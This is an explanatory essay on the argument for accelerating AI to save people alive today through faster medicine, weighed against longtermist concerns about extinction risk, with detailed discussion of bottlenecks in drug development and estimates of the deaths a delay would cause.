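# Speeding Up AI for the Sake of People Alive Today: The Argument and the Longtermist Reply

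## The argument in outline and where it comes from

Several writers on AI ethics argue that advanced AI should arrive sooner, for the sake of people alive today. Their reasons are mostly medical. AI that could do the work of human scientists might find treatments for cancer, heart disease and ageing decades earlier, in time to help people who would otherwise die first. Many AI researchers want to slow or halt development because they fear that advanced AI could escape human control and kill everyone. Much of the disagreement concerns people who do not exist yet. If humanity survives, future people could outnumber those alive today many times over. Longtermists hold that effects on the long-term future should be a major consideration, or the most important one, in what we do now. They conclude that even a small added risk of extinction outweighs the lives that faster medicine would save.

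### Terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at such work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose papers frame much of this debate, does not draw a sharp line between the two because his reasoning does not depend on one. Acceleration means any policy or work that brings such systems sooner than they would otherwise come. Delay, or a pause, means any policy that postpones their development or deployment.

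Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or to drastically and permanently reduce its potential. Writers on AI usually use the term for the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future value. If AI killed every human and then built a flourishing civilisation of its own, the outcome would be an existential catastrophe under the second definition but not the first.

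The catastrophe probability, often written p(doom), is the chance that launching advanced AI kills everyone. It is narrower than existential risk, because a permanent world dictatorship that left everybody alive would be an existential catastrophe but would not add to p(doom). It is also narrower than the chance that AI is misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with what people want. Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that a misaligned superintelligence might well leave some humans alive. In such cases, he suggests reading p(doom) as the expected share of the population that dies, so a 10% chance of killing everyone counts the same as certainly killing 10% of people.

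The mortality hazard is a person's chance of dying per year. If it stays constant at m, the chance of still being alive after t years is e^(−mt), and summing that chance over all future years gives a life expectancy of 1/m. Bostrom uses a hazard of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, for the present world population, whose members have about 40 years left on average. His second value is about 0.07% a year, the hazard for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. Anyone who kept that hazard permanently could expect to live some 1,400 years. A constant hazard is a simplification, since real hazards rise steeply with age, but it shows why these writers care so much about ageing. Success against ageing would add far more years per person than a cure for any one disease.

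How bad extinction would be depends on whether adding good lives makes the world better. On an impersonal view in population ethics it does, even though the absence of those lives would have harmed nobody, so extinction destroys the value of every life that would have followed. This view gets its force from the possible size of the future. *An animated introduction to longtermism*, narrated by Robert Miles, describes trillions upon trillions of people spread over countless star systems. Whether these possible people ever exist depends on what we do.

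On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone, usually someone who already exists or will exist anyway. Extinction is then bad because of what it does to those people. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that it would shorten six billion lives by perhaps 40 years on average, a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease. He also noted that any policy large enough to shape the future changes which sperm meets which egg, and so who is born. Hardly anyone in the far future could complain about such a policy, because without it they would never have existed. So in practice, someone who holds a person-affecting view has mainly existing people to consider.

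### The premises

The case for acceleration needs five premises:

1. Advanced AI could do the work of human researchers.
2. This would speed up medicine and lower mortality.
3. Each year of delay therefore costs the lives of existing people.
4. Delay would lower the catastrophe probability by little.
5. The interests of possible people do not swamp those of existing people.

Hence governments and developers should bring advanced AI sooner.

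Matthew Barnett, the most persistent advocate of this reasoning, presents all five premises in his essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), though he does not number them. Barnett co-founded and writes for Mechanize, a company whose business is to speed up AI capabilities, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. That is a reason to look hard at the premises that rest on his own judgement of the evidence, most clearly premise 4, but it does not refute any premise.

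Premises 1, 2 and 4 are empirical forecasts. Even some people who expect a great deal from AI dispute premise 2, because much of biology has to happen in living bodies at its own speed. Martin Borch Jensen, founder of Gordian Biotechnology, told Transformer for *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* that AI will stall on questions for which nobody can produce data at scale. Premise 3 follows from premises 1 and 2 by arithmetic if the new treatments would reach patients reasonably fast. It also makes the moral assumption that a death from old age that medicine could have prevented is the same kind of loss as a death in an AI catastrophe. Someone who thinks it much worse for a child to die violently than for a ninety-year-old to die in bed will weigh the harm of delay differently.

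Premise 1 concerns general systems. In a comment of March 2026, Barnett rejected the alternative of speeding up only specialised tools, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, and slowing everything else. He expects AlphaFold to do far less for human health than general-purpose agents that can replace human workers across many jobs, and he thinks the abilities that make such agents useful also make them dangerous. If he is right, it is impossible to get most of the medical benefits without accepting most of the risk.

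Premise 4 is about how much delay would reduce the danger from AI. It doesn't imply that AI is safe, because the danger could be large and still fall slowly. Barnett believes both that the probability of extinction from AI is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. Still, he would gladly accept a one-year delay that lowered that probability by ten percentage points, and he would refuse a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point.

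A rough count of deaths shows why those two offers look so different. With eight billion people alive, cutting extinction risk by ten percentage points prevents 800 million expected deaths, while about 60 million people die during a one-year delay at the present rate. Cutting the risk by one percentage point prevents 80 million expected deaths, while about 600 million people die during a ten-year delay. Even if AI could have prevented only a quarter of those 600 million deaths, the longer delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented. The calculation ignores how many years of life each person loses, and it assumes that someone can estimate the safety gained.

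The whole sum depends on premise 5, the moral premise. If possible people count fully, reducing existential risk matters far more than avoiding delay. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that a standard utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. Barnett defends premise 5 on both moral and empirical grounds. He says he chooses to give existing people substantial weight, which many of his readers regard as partiality. He also says that nobody can predict the effects of AI policy over billions of years. A reader could accept this empirical claim while holding that future people matter just as much as the living.

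The conclusion is weaker than the word "acceleration" suggests. Barnett accepts that some slowdowns would be justified, and in 2024 he framed his position as a judgement about whether to go somewhat faster or somewhat slower than now. In a comment on the 2026 essay, a forum user called titotal asked how fast AI progress should be. The five premises give a reason to count the harm from each delay, but the right speed would still depend on estimates of the danger.

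### History

The idea long predates the current AI boom. *Astronomical Waste* is best known as an argument for caution, but in its last section Bostrom asked what a utilitarian with a person-affecting view should do. If people alive today had no real chance of surviving until humanity settles space, he saw no easy answer, and reducing existential risk would have to compete with other good causes. But he thought an estimate below about 1% was unwarranted, given the poor record of technological forecasting and the possibility of a breakthrough in life extension. People alive today might then gain enormously from advanced technology if they survived to receive it. He concluded that such a utilitarian should emphasise speed, and balance the risk that people die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe kills the species. Bostrom was writing about technology in general, and he gave the point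 only a couple of pages.

Twenty years later the dilemma came up over AI. In 2023, Josh Cason, a Twitter user, asked people calling for a moratorium on AI development to think of the terminally ill, who might not live until Christmas. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper's post *The costs of caution* took up his objection. (The audio edition credits both of them, though the text is in the first person singular.) The post concedes nearly all of the accelerationist case about AI's benefits. Some 150,000 people die every day, and sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. Five million families a year lose a child under five. The world now has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers; with AI it could have the equivalent of hundreds of millions, each well beyond human level. On this reasoning, anyone who expected a cure for cancer by 2200 should think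 there is a good chance of one within years of the arrival of AI that can do what human researchers do.

The post's author had hoped since the age of fifteen that ageing research would come in time for their grandparents, who were in their nineties when the post was written, and thought that hastening AI might be the grandparents' best chance of living more than a few more years. The author nevertheless wanted AI to slow down, because the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe seemed too high. A footnote explains that this estimate assumes little progress on building such systems safely, and that the author would be optimistic if there were more time. The author therefore accepts premises 1 to 3 and rejects premise 4. Someone who is not a longtermist can oppose acceleration on the same grounds if they believe that waiting would make AI much safer.

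Barnett argued the other side on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible and that includes many longtermists. On 25 April 2024, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread he had opened in 2020, he listed the beliefs that set him apart from most of that movement. He predicted that AI would eventually substitute for human researchers and speed up medicine, and he thought that aligning AI with human wishes would probably be somewhat easy. Together, these beliefs made AI development look good for people alive when it happens. But he did not think he would cure ageing if doing so raised the probability of human extinction by something like 40 percentage points.

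Hardly anyone had worked through the person-affecting side of the question at that point. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who often argued with Barnett on the same thread, had written in February 2024 that it was unclear whether acceleration would be good or bad for existing people. He blamed the neglect on what he called the curse of cryonics, in which a strange and important problem gets no attention because everyone able to notice it is working on related problems that are even stranger and more important.

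The neglect ended in 2026. In January, Barnett published his fullest statement of the argument, directed at Bostrom's 2003 argument. Bostrom released a working paper the same year that takes the person-affecting perspective and finds that existing people should often accept quite high probabilities of catastrophe. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He objects to the more common comparison with Russian roulette because a player who declines is safe. The paper does not withdraw his 2003 argument. He leaves the impersonal perspective for later work and warns that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

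Some of the people with the most to gain from faster AI are not persuaded by the argument. Emma Pierson's essay *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (2026) describes living, at 35, with an inherited mutation that gives her a one in four risk of breast cancer by 40. Surgeons had just removed her ovaries. She writes that this would be a wonderful time for a superintelligent AI to cure cancer, but that she finds herself hoping for delays.

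### Two neighbouring arguments

Barnett has also defended a separate case for acceleration, based on the moral worth of AI systems themselves. He set it out in his thread in February 2024 and returned to the subject that April in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024). Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare, whether or not that welfare is human. If AIs are conscious, their welfare counts like ours, and there could eventually be enormous numbers of them. A total utilitarian might therefore welcome them as successors and want them to arrive early.

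The successor argument gives no special weight to people already alive, and it could favour a launch that killed all of them. In the argument from medicine, that outcome is the great danger, and Barnett calls it an absolute disaster for the eight billion people now alive. Someone certain that machines cannot be conscious must reject the successor argument but can still want AI for the sake of the sick. The two arguments overlap at one point, because Barnett relies on a surviving AI civilisation in his reply to the longtermists.

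Other people favour acceleration because they value growth or innovation in itself. In the argument from medicine, growth is only a means. Barnett lists prosperity and a greater variety of products among the benefits of AI, but he counts them as benefits to living people. His presumption in favour of the freedom to innovate is a further reason that does not depend on any estimate of lives saved. If a slower path would keep more existing people alive, the five premises would not support the faster one, however much growth it brought.

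## How AI could speed up medicine, and what would still take time

The case for acceleration depends on AI becoming able to do the work of human medical researchers, and on the results reaching patients soon enough to lower mortality. Few people who write on the subject doubt that AI will help medical research, but they disagree about what slows it now. If new treatments are slow to arrive because good researchers are scarce, AI could shorten the wait enormously. But if the delay comes from slow-growing cells, long trials, regulators and factories, even millions of brilliant researchers would spend much of their time waiting.

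### From copied researchers to treated patients

Educating a biomedical researcher takes decades. An AI model is expensive to train, but its developer can then run as many copies as the available computers allow. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, estimated that the computers needed to train a sufficiently powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work on separate problems or together on one.

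The usual route to a new drug begins with a target, a molecule in the body whose activity contributes to the disease. Researchers look for a compound that changes what the target does, improve that compound, and test it in cells and animals before starting trials in people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives the US Food and Drug Administration's typical figures for these trials. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people over several months. Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients and can last two years. Phase 3 compares the drug with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients and takes one to four years. The regulator then reviews the results, and if it approves the drug, somebody has to manufacture it and get it to patients.

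AI could help at each of these steps by searching the literature for targets, designing molecules, predicting which ones will be toxic, planning experiments and interpreting the results. Amodei thinks sceptics underrate the possibilities because they picture AI as a tool for analysing data that humans have collected. He imagines a virtual biologist that runs experiments through laboratory robots, or directs human staff as a professor directs graduate students, and that invents new measurement methods when the old ones are inadequate.

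Some drugs are discovered without first identifying a biological target. Saloni Dattani, who hosts the medical podcast *Hard Drugs* with Jacob Trefethen, describes on the show how the Chinese scientist Tu Youyou searched more than 2,000 old medical texts for malaria remedies, picked out a few hundred, tested some dozens and eventually isolated artemisinin. In the 1990s, researchers testing a compound called xanomeline against Alzheimer's disease noticed that patients had fewer hallucinations. They shelved it because xanomeline caused so much vomiting and stomach pain. Other scientists later found that it acted on similar receptors in the brain and the gut, and paired it with a second drug that blocks the effect in the gut. Regulators approved the combination for schizophrenia in 2024.

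Trefethen is hopeful that AI could spot more such connections, and finds it odd that people missed the past ones for so long. Many of the drugs would be simple pills that manufacturers already know how to make cheaply. Dattani agrees that discovery is one of the more promising areas, but points out that most leads fail. Someone still has to test them in cells, animals and people, and when few patients take a drug, there may be too little data to tell whether it helps.

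### Amodei's compressed century

In the best-known forecast of this speedup, Amodei predicted in October 2024 that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He counted those years from the arrival of "powerful AI", by which he meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and available in millions of copies. He thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026.

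He starts by claiming that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are general tools, such as gene editing or cheap genome sequencing. He gives several reasons to think talent limits how fast they come. The same few people make them repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing technique CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see its use. Many also do not depend on one another, so many researchers could pursue them in parallel. He guesses that powerful AI could speed up these discoveries at least tenfold.

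Amodei does not expect a hundredfold speed-up, because he thinks there are limits to what more intelligence can achieve. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can plan the next. Data can also be lacking, as in particle physics, where there are too few measurements to choose between the many theories. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead, and laws and habits restrict what researchers may do with human subjects. Amodei expects these constraints to slow progress a lot at first and less later, for instance when AI develops laboratory methods that replace some animal experiments.

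He worries less about clinical trials than most people do, because he blames much of their length on weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months, and weighing so small a benefit against the side effects takes a huge study. A drug that works very well needs fewer trial patients and gets approved faster. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 took nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough. In his view, medicine could be transformed within a decade if drugs took about a year each and many were tested at once. He expected the results to include cutting cancer deaths by 95% or more, preventing Alzheimer's disease and extending the human lifespan to around 150 years.

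The vaccine example is weaker than it looks, because those trials finished quickly partly as a result of how widespread the virus was. Enough unvaccinated volunteers fell ill within months to show whether the vaccines worked. Researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's have to wait for healthy people to develop the disease. Amodei recognises this problem with ageing, which takes decades, and says researchers need reliable biomarkers, measurements that show early on whether a treatment is slowing the process. Nobody can be sure that a biomarker predicts longer life until some of the people tested have lived longer. For at least the first treatments, people would therefore have to either wait a long time or use them without being sure they extend life.

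### How much time a faster laboratory saves

Testing and approval limit how much time faster discovery can save. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to reach patients, 4 for discovery and 8 for testing and approval. If AI makes discovery 100 times faster, the 4 years shrink to about two weeks, but the whole process still takes slightly more than 8 years, about a third less than before. Making discovery a million times faster would save only about two more weeks.

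That calculation follows a single drug. More researchers could also send many more drugs into trials at the same time, and AI might choose better ones. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* separates the speed of a trial from its chance of success, which Amodei tends to talk about as if they were the same thing. About 90% of drugs that enter trials fail. If AI cut the failure rate to 70%, three times as many drugs would succeed, though none would arrive any sooner.

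A patient with two years to live gains nothing from a drug that is eight years away. The timing of AI still matters for later patients, because if AI arrives five years later, so does the drug, and people who fall ill in the meantime miss it.

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, generalizes this reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In his model, research consists of many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people, and one parameter sets how much the worst-performed tasks limit total output. Earlier estimates put that parameter at about −1 for the median field of science, which makes total output the harmonic mean of the outputs of the separate tasks. Total output therefore stays low if any sizeable share of the tasks has low output. Amdahl's law in computer science and the example of the 12-year drug are both special cases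 of this model.

Roughly a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. Suppose machines became infinitely good at everything they already do, while people worked no faster. For each dollar spent, progress would speed up by a factor of

(1 − 1/3)^(−2) = 2.25

Half of that effect comes from removing the delay caused by the machine tasks, which multiplies progress by 1.5. The other half comes from moving the money spent on those tasks to the human tasks, which multiplies it by 1.5 again. If AI could do only half of the machine tasks, because the other half need microscopes, centrifuges and buildings, the overall factor would be 1.44.

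Much larger gains become possible once AI takes over tasks that people do now. If people kept a share ρ of their present tasks and machines were infinitely good at everything else, research would speed up by a factor of (2ρ/3)^(−2). It would go 4 times as fast if AI took over a quarter of the human tasks, and 225 times as fast if it took over nine tenths. A tenfold speedup would require AI to take over slightly more than half.

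On these assumptions, Amodei's tenfold speed-up requires AI to do most of what biologists now do, including laboratory work, because getting better at desk work alone would not be enough. The speed-up therefore depends heavily on his idea of AI as a virtual biologist that runs a laboratory. Jones leaves the share of work that AI can do to be measured field by field, but he names drug development as a field where experiments make up so much of the work that even superintelligence might speed it up only modestly.

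### Where new treatments get stuck

Trefethen wrote a series of blog posts on the question in 2025, beginning with *What does AI progress mean for medical progress?* He and Dattani then discussed it for more than four hours in the *Hard Drugs* episode *Will AI solve medicine?* After drug discovery, they cover the reliability of animal models, proof that a drug works in people and is safe, manufacturing, health care, research funding, and finally trust and ambition. Only the first few are scientific problems in the ordinary sense, but the others can also keep a drug from helping patients, for example when a clinic cannot afford it or a patient refuses to take it.

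Trefethen writes that many of his friends in San Francisco expect AI agents to work out the human body in a few years with as few experiments as possible, after which everyone will get a personal regimen of pills. People who have worked in drug development, he says, are more likely to point to Eroom's law, the observation that new drugs have become steadily more expensive to develop. The name is Moore's law spelled backwards, since computer chips have become steadily cheaper. In their experience, drugs usually stall after discovery, because they turn out to be toxic, the trials cost too much, or a new kind of therapy proves hard to manufacture.

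Past enthusiasm is a reason for caution even about discovery. Dattani quotes the biologist Claus Wilke, who remembers papers giving the impression that scientists had solved one problem after another in computational protein design between 2003 and 2009. Scientists are still working on all of those problems. Wilke thinks researchers have mostly applied AI where data were plentiful and success was likely, so its record there is a poor guide to how it will do in the rest of biology.

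The diseases that kill most people have the least suitable data. As Transformer explains, a single faulty molecule causes cystic fibrosis or sickle cell anaemia, but cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's have more complex causes. AI does best with individual molecules, which are several levels of biological organisation below a failing organ. To learn how the common diseases develop, researchers need to follow people as they age, which AI cannot speed up.

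Emilia Javorsky goes further and denies that a lack of intelligence holds back cures for cancer. She is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns against racing to build superintelligence. Her father died of cancer more than a decade ago, and when she went back to the medical literature, she found that the survival rate for his disease had hardly changed. She told the Center for Humane Technology's podcast that there are already more scientists than laboratories can support. By some estimates, the time it takes medical knowledge to double has fallen from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days now, yet the number of new treatments that regulators approve has stayed roughly flat. She also thinks that biology lacks the basic rules that let AI make such progress in mathematics and physics, and that cancer turns out to be more complicated and individual as researchers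 learn more about it.

The flat approvals are good evidence against a simple link between knowledge and cures. They are weaker evidence about AI, because a shortage of understanding would also produce more papers than anyone has time to read. Javorsky's point about laboratories is harder to answer. If there are too few lab benches for today's scientists, adding a million virtual scientists will lengthen the wait unless they can also build and run benches.

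She also objects to where the money goes. She puts spending on superintelligence and its infrastructure at more than $540 billion in 2026, against $7.2 billion a year for the US National Cancer Institute, while venture funding for biotechnology is at a ten-year low. The comparison does not show that investors would otherwise have put the money into cancer research. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, agrees with much of her essay, especially its attack on the idea that the right algorithm would make cancer go away. He calls Amodei's hope of doubling lifespans within a decade deluded.

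### The economy as the bottleneck

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who work at Mechanize and want AI sooner for the sake of medicine, argue in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress* that most of the AI world has misidentified the main obstacle. They say the world economy is too small to support the medicine people hope for, however good its medical research.

Their main example is the MRI scanner. Medical research alone could not have put one in every large hospital in 1925. The scanner needs a superconducting magnet cooled with liquid helium, and reliable helium plants did not exist until the middle of the century. It also needs sensitive radio electronics, which were primitive before the 1940s, and cheap computers to turn the signals into pictures, which came in the 1970s. None of these industries developed in order to make scanners. Penicillin also depended on other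 industries. Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928, but it had little use outside the laboratory until the Second World War, when engineers who had learned to make explosives, aviation fuel and rubber in bulk used the same skills to grow the mould.

Barnett and colleagues expect treatments that could take people past the age of 120 to have similar needs. Machines that repair cells one molecule at a time, for example, would require materials and factories that do not exist. Besides AI medical researchers, the world would therefore need AI workers to build the plants, check quality, run the supply chains and develop related industries. Barnett and colleagues imagine trillions of AI chips doing this work around the world.

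The two histories show that medicine often depends on other industries, but they are less convincing as evidence that it depends on the size of the whole economy. Penicillin became plentiful within a few years of governments deciding to pay for it, which suggests that a determined effort can build the necessary industry without waiting for the rest of the economy to grow. Plenty of useful medicine needs no new industry. For example, if AI found that an existing pill prevents strokes, factories could start making more of it almost at once. The essay's argument is strongest for radical life extension and weakest for the ordinary drugs that could help people over the next ten years.

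If cures have to wait for a new industrial base, they will come later than Amodei expects and fewer of today's old people will live to see them, which is awkward for the case for acceleration. Mechanize sells training environments for AI that writes software, and the essay concedes that this work will not directly produce medical breakthroughs. It presents better software as a step towards the growth that will produce them, and ends by inviting readers to apply for a job.

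### Results in patients

The best test so far of AI drug design is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Existing drugs can slow it but not reverse it. Insilico used one AI system to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and another to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, a 2024 paper by the company's scientists, reports that going from the target to a candidate ready for the final tests before human trials took about 18 months.

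AI accounts for only part of this kind of speedup. In City News Service's *AI-Driven Drug Research Hastens Discovery, But Can It Lead to Clinical Success?* (2026), Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that this part of the work normally takes about four and a half years and that his company can do it in as little as nine to twelve months. He estimated that working in China saves about two of those years with or without AI.

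Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) reported the phase 2a trial in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. They randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which. The trial mainly tested safety. Depending on the dose, 72% to 83% of patients on the drug had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on the placebo. The side effects that most often led patients to stop treatment were liver problems and diarrhoea.

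The encouraging result came from a secondary measure, the amount of air a patient can forcibly breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98 millilitres (95% confidence interval 11 to 186) in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 (interval for the change −116 to 76) in the 17 on placebo. The difference is about 119 millilitres, but the groups were small, and a rough calculation from the two intervals gives a plausible range of about −10 to +250. Chance could still explain the difference, though the trial was a good reason to run a bigger one.

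Insilico Medicine (2026) gave the drug to the first patient in that bigger trial on 9 September 2026. According to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026), the trial will include 320 patients at 47 sites in China and run until the end of 2029. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start if things go well. Each patient takes the drug or placebo for 52 weeks, and shortening that year would change what the trial measures. The remaining two years or more are mostly for finding patients, starting them at different times and handling the results. Better organisation could shorten that part, and AI might help.

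No drug discovered or designed with AI had full FDA approval by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is zasocitinib, which the agency should decide on in early 2027, but its discoverers relied on physics-based simulation as well as machine learning. There is no agreed standard for what counts as an AI drug, and people in the industry disagree about whether zasocitinib is one.

Success rates in earlier trials are promising, but the evidence is limited. A 2024 analysis cited by City News Service found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered drugs got through phase 1, well above the FDA's typical figure of about 70%. Only 40% succeeded in phase 2, which was no better than usual according to the analysis. PYMNTS, in *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* (2026), is more favourable, reporting that 45% advanced from phase 2, against 29% for the industry as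 a whole. The two reports give similar phase 2 figures for AI drugs and differ mainly in the baseline they use for comparison.

If the better rates held up, about 38 of every 100 AI-designed drugs would reach phase 3, compared with 20 to 23 of every 100 ordinary ones. That would be a substantial gain, but most drugs that reach phase 3 fail there, and too few AI-designed drugs have finished it to calculate a success rate. Insilico's chief scientific officer, Ren Feng, told City News Service that AI has not yet shown a higher rate of clinical success. The Nobel laureate Michael Levitt said at the same event that one reason is that scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients.

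### What scientists report

Surveys of working scientists suggest that slow experiments are already limiting the gains from faster thinking. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) drew on a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini, and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. On average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

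About 44% of respondents said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Codreanu told Peter Hall, for *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

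These are the scientists' own impressions, and Hall notes that recruiting through online panels may have drawn in too many keen users of AI. Most of the researchers behind the study work for Google, which sells AI. But those biases would probably make AI look more useful, so they don't explain the reports of a bottleneck later in the research process. The growing backlog is partly good news, because it gives scientists more ideas to choose from. If AI can help them choose the best, each experiment will be more valuable.

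Other surveys had similar results. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists, found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. The Pistoia Alliance surveyed 300 industry leaders in spring 2026, and 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork, compared with 1% in the wet lab, where people handle cells and chemicals (R&D World, *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*). In March 2026, Ginkgo Bioworks opened an automated laboratory service that runs experiments from instructions in plain language. But the Stanford scientist James Zou told Hall that automation is still mostly limited to certain chemistry experiments and becomes much harder when animals are involved.

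As of late 2026, Amodei's forecast has partly come true, and the rest is still open. AI can now prove unsolved mathematical theorems, which is part of his definition of powerful AI, but medicine has not kept up. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) conclude that AI is not yet driving drug development. In March, David Ricks, the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, told an interviewer that language models are not particularly good at biology or chemistry because they learn from human language (Fortune, 2026).

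Ricks's complaint applies best to a chatbot working from memory. Newer systems, such as Anthropic's research assistant Claude Science, can use specialised tools and databases. In RJ Mackenzie's *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, the neuroscientist Stephen Francis reports that its suggestions for the next analysis often include his own top three and a couple he had not thought of. Even if the period in Amodei's forecast started today, it would not end until between 2031 and 2036. But rentosertib's current trial will take three of those years, so to arrive in time, a drug would need to enter human trials soon or get through them much faster.

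### Specialised tools or general agents

If specialised medical AI could deliver most of the benefit, governments could compromise by encouraging tools that predict how proteins fold or read scans, which don't threaten anyone's survival, and slowing down the general systems that might. Guy Raveh proposed roughly this in February 2026, in a comment on Barnett's essay against the longtermists. He wrote that most of AI's scientific advances so far seemed to come from tools like AlphaFold, and most of the problems from language models.

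Javorsky makes the same case with examples from medicine. AI is already good at finding breast cancer in mammograms because radiologists have labelled many high-quality images. It can predict whether a new compound will be toxic because chemists have long records of toxic compounds. It can also help surgeons see whether they have removed all of a tumour. Small companies and universities built each of these systems for a single purpose, with carefully chosen data. She thinks advocates of superintelligence wrongly use these successes to support their promise that a much larger general model will cure cancer.

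Barnett replied in March 2026, partly by repeating the MRI argument. He said better medical AI would not on its own reverse ageing, cure cancer or prevent Alzheimer's, because new treatments depend on industries that somebody has to build, and only general agents could supply the labour. He also claimed that the same abilities make such agents both useful and dangerous.

Rentosertib counts against the MRI argument, at least for ordinary drugs. Insilico used specialised systems to find the drug's target and design its molecule, and the drug is waiting for trial results rather than a new industry. Codreanu and colleagues provide some support for Barnett, since they found that scientists use language models for coding, analysis and writing, and specialised models for predictions within their field. A ban on language models would therefore slow down the people who use the specialised tools. But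 a pause on more capable systems would let those scientists keep the models they already use.

The link between usefulness and danger is plausible as a broad rule, but it does not settle how much medicine would lose under such a pause. That depends on why it takes years to get from a promising molecule to a treated patient. In rentosertib's phase 3 trial, one of the three years is needed to see what the drug does to a person's lungs, and a general agent could do little to shorten it. Much of the rest is recruitment, coordination and paperwork. Patients would lose a great deal from a pause if general agents could take over that work in every trial and eventually run the laboratories and factories too. But if trials remain slow because the body takes time to respond to treatment, specialised tools could deliver much of the benefit at far less risk.

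## What a delay would cost in lives

About 61 million people died in 2023, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *The top 10 causes of death* (2026). Ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply, killed 9.5 million of them. Stroke killed 6.8 million and dementia 2.1 million. Our World in Data's *Causes of Death*, which uses slightly different estimates, attributes 75% of deaths to noncommunicable diseases, including 32% to cardiovascular disease and 18% to cancer. Infections caused about 14%, and poor nutrition and complications of pregnancy and birth nearly 4%. Accidents, suicides and killings caused most of the rest.

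In 2024, 4.9 million children under five and 2.1 million older children, adolescents and young people died, according to *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026) by UN IGME, a United Nations group that estimates child deaths. Nearly nine in ten deaths that year came later in life. The United Nations expects more than half of all deaths to occur at 80 or older by the late 2050s, up from 17% in 1995.

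The number of deaths each year is rising because the world's population is growing and ageing. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024) gives UN projections of 64 million deaths in 2026, 74 million in 2035 and 92 million in 2050. These projections assume no revolution in medicine, so they are a reasonable guide to how many people would die while the world waited for advanced AI.

### Barnett's sum and the one-point rule

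In an online debate about pausing AI, Barnett compared the lives a pause would lose with the lives it would save. He was answering a critic who had once argued that the chance of an AI catastrophe was at least 2%, and he supposed that a ten-year pause would halve that risk to 1%. He also assumed an average of 68 million deaths a year, all of which AI-driven medicine could have prevented. On these assumptions, the pause would lose 680 million lives, or 8.3% of the people alive today, while the lower risk would save an expected 82 million, about an eighth as many. Even a two-year pause that halved the risk would lose more lives than it saved, because about 136 million people would die during it.

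UN projections support Barnett's estimate of the number of deaths, with a total of 685 million for 2026 to 2035. He is less careful in his 2026 essay, where he writes that nearly a billion people who might otherwise have been saved would die in a decade of delay. The UN does not project close to a billion deaths from all causes in any ten-year period until about the middle of the century.

The sum leads to a general rule. Let N be the number of people alive, D the number who die each year, and Δp the amount by which a delay of d years lowers the catastrophe probability. The delay prevents Δp × N expected deaths and, on Barnett's assumption, costs D × d. It pays off for existing people if

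Δp / d > D / N = 68 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.83% a year

So a delay has to cut the risk by roughly one percentage point for every year it lasts. Barnett's critic accepted this for anyone who gives future lives no weight, but expected a delay to cut the risk by notably more.

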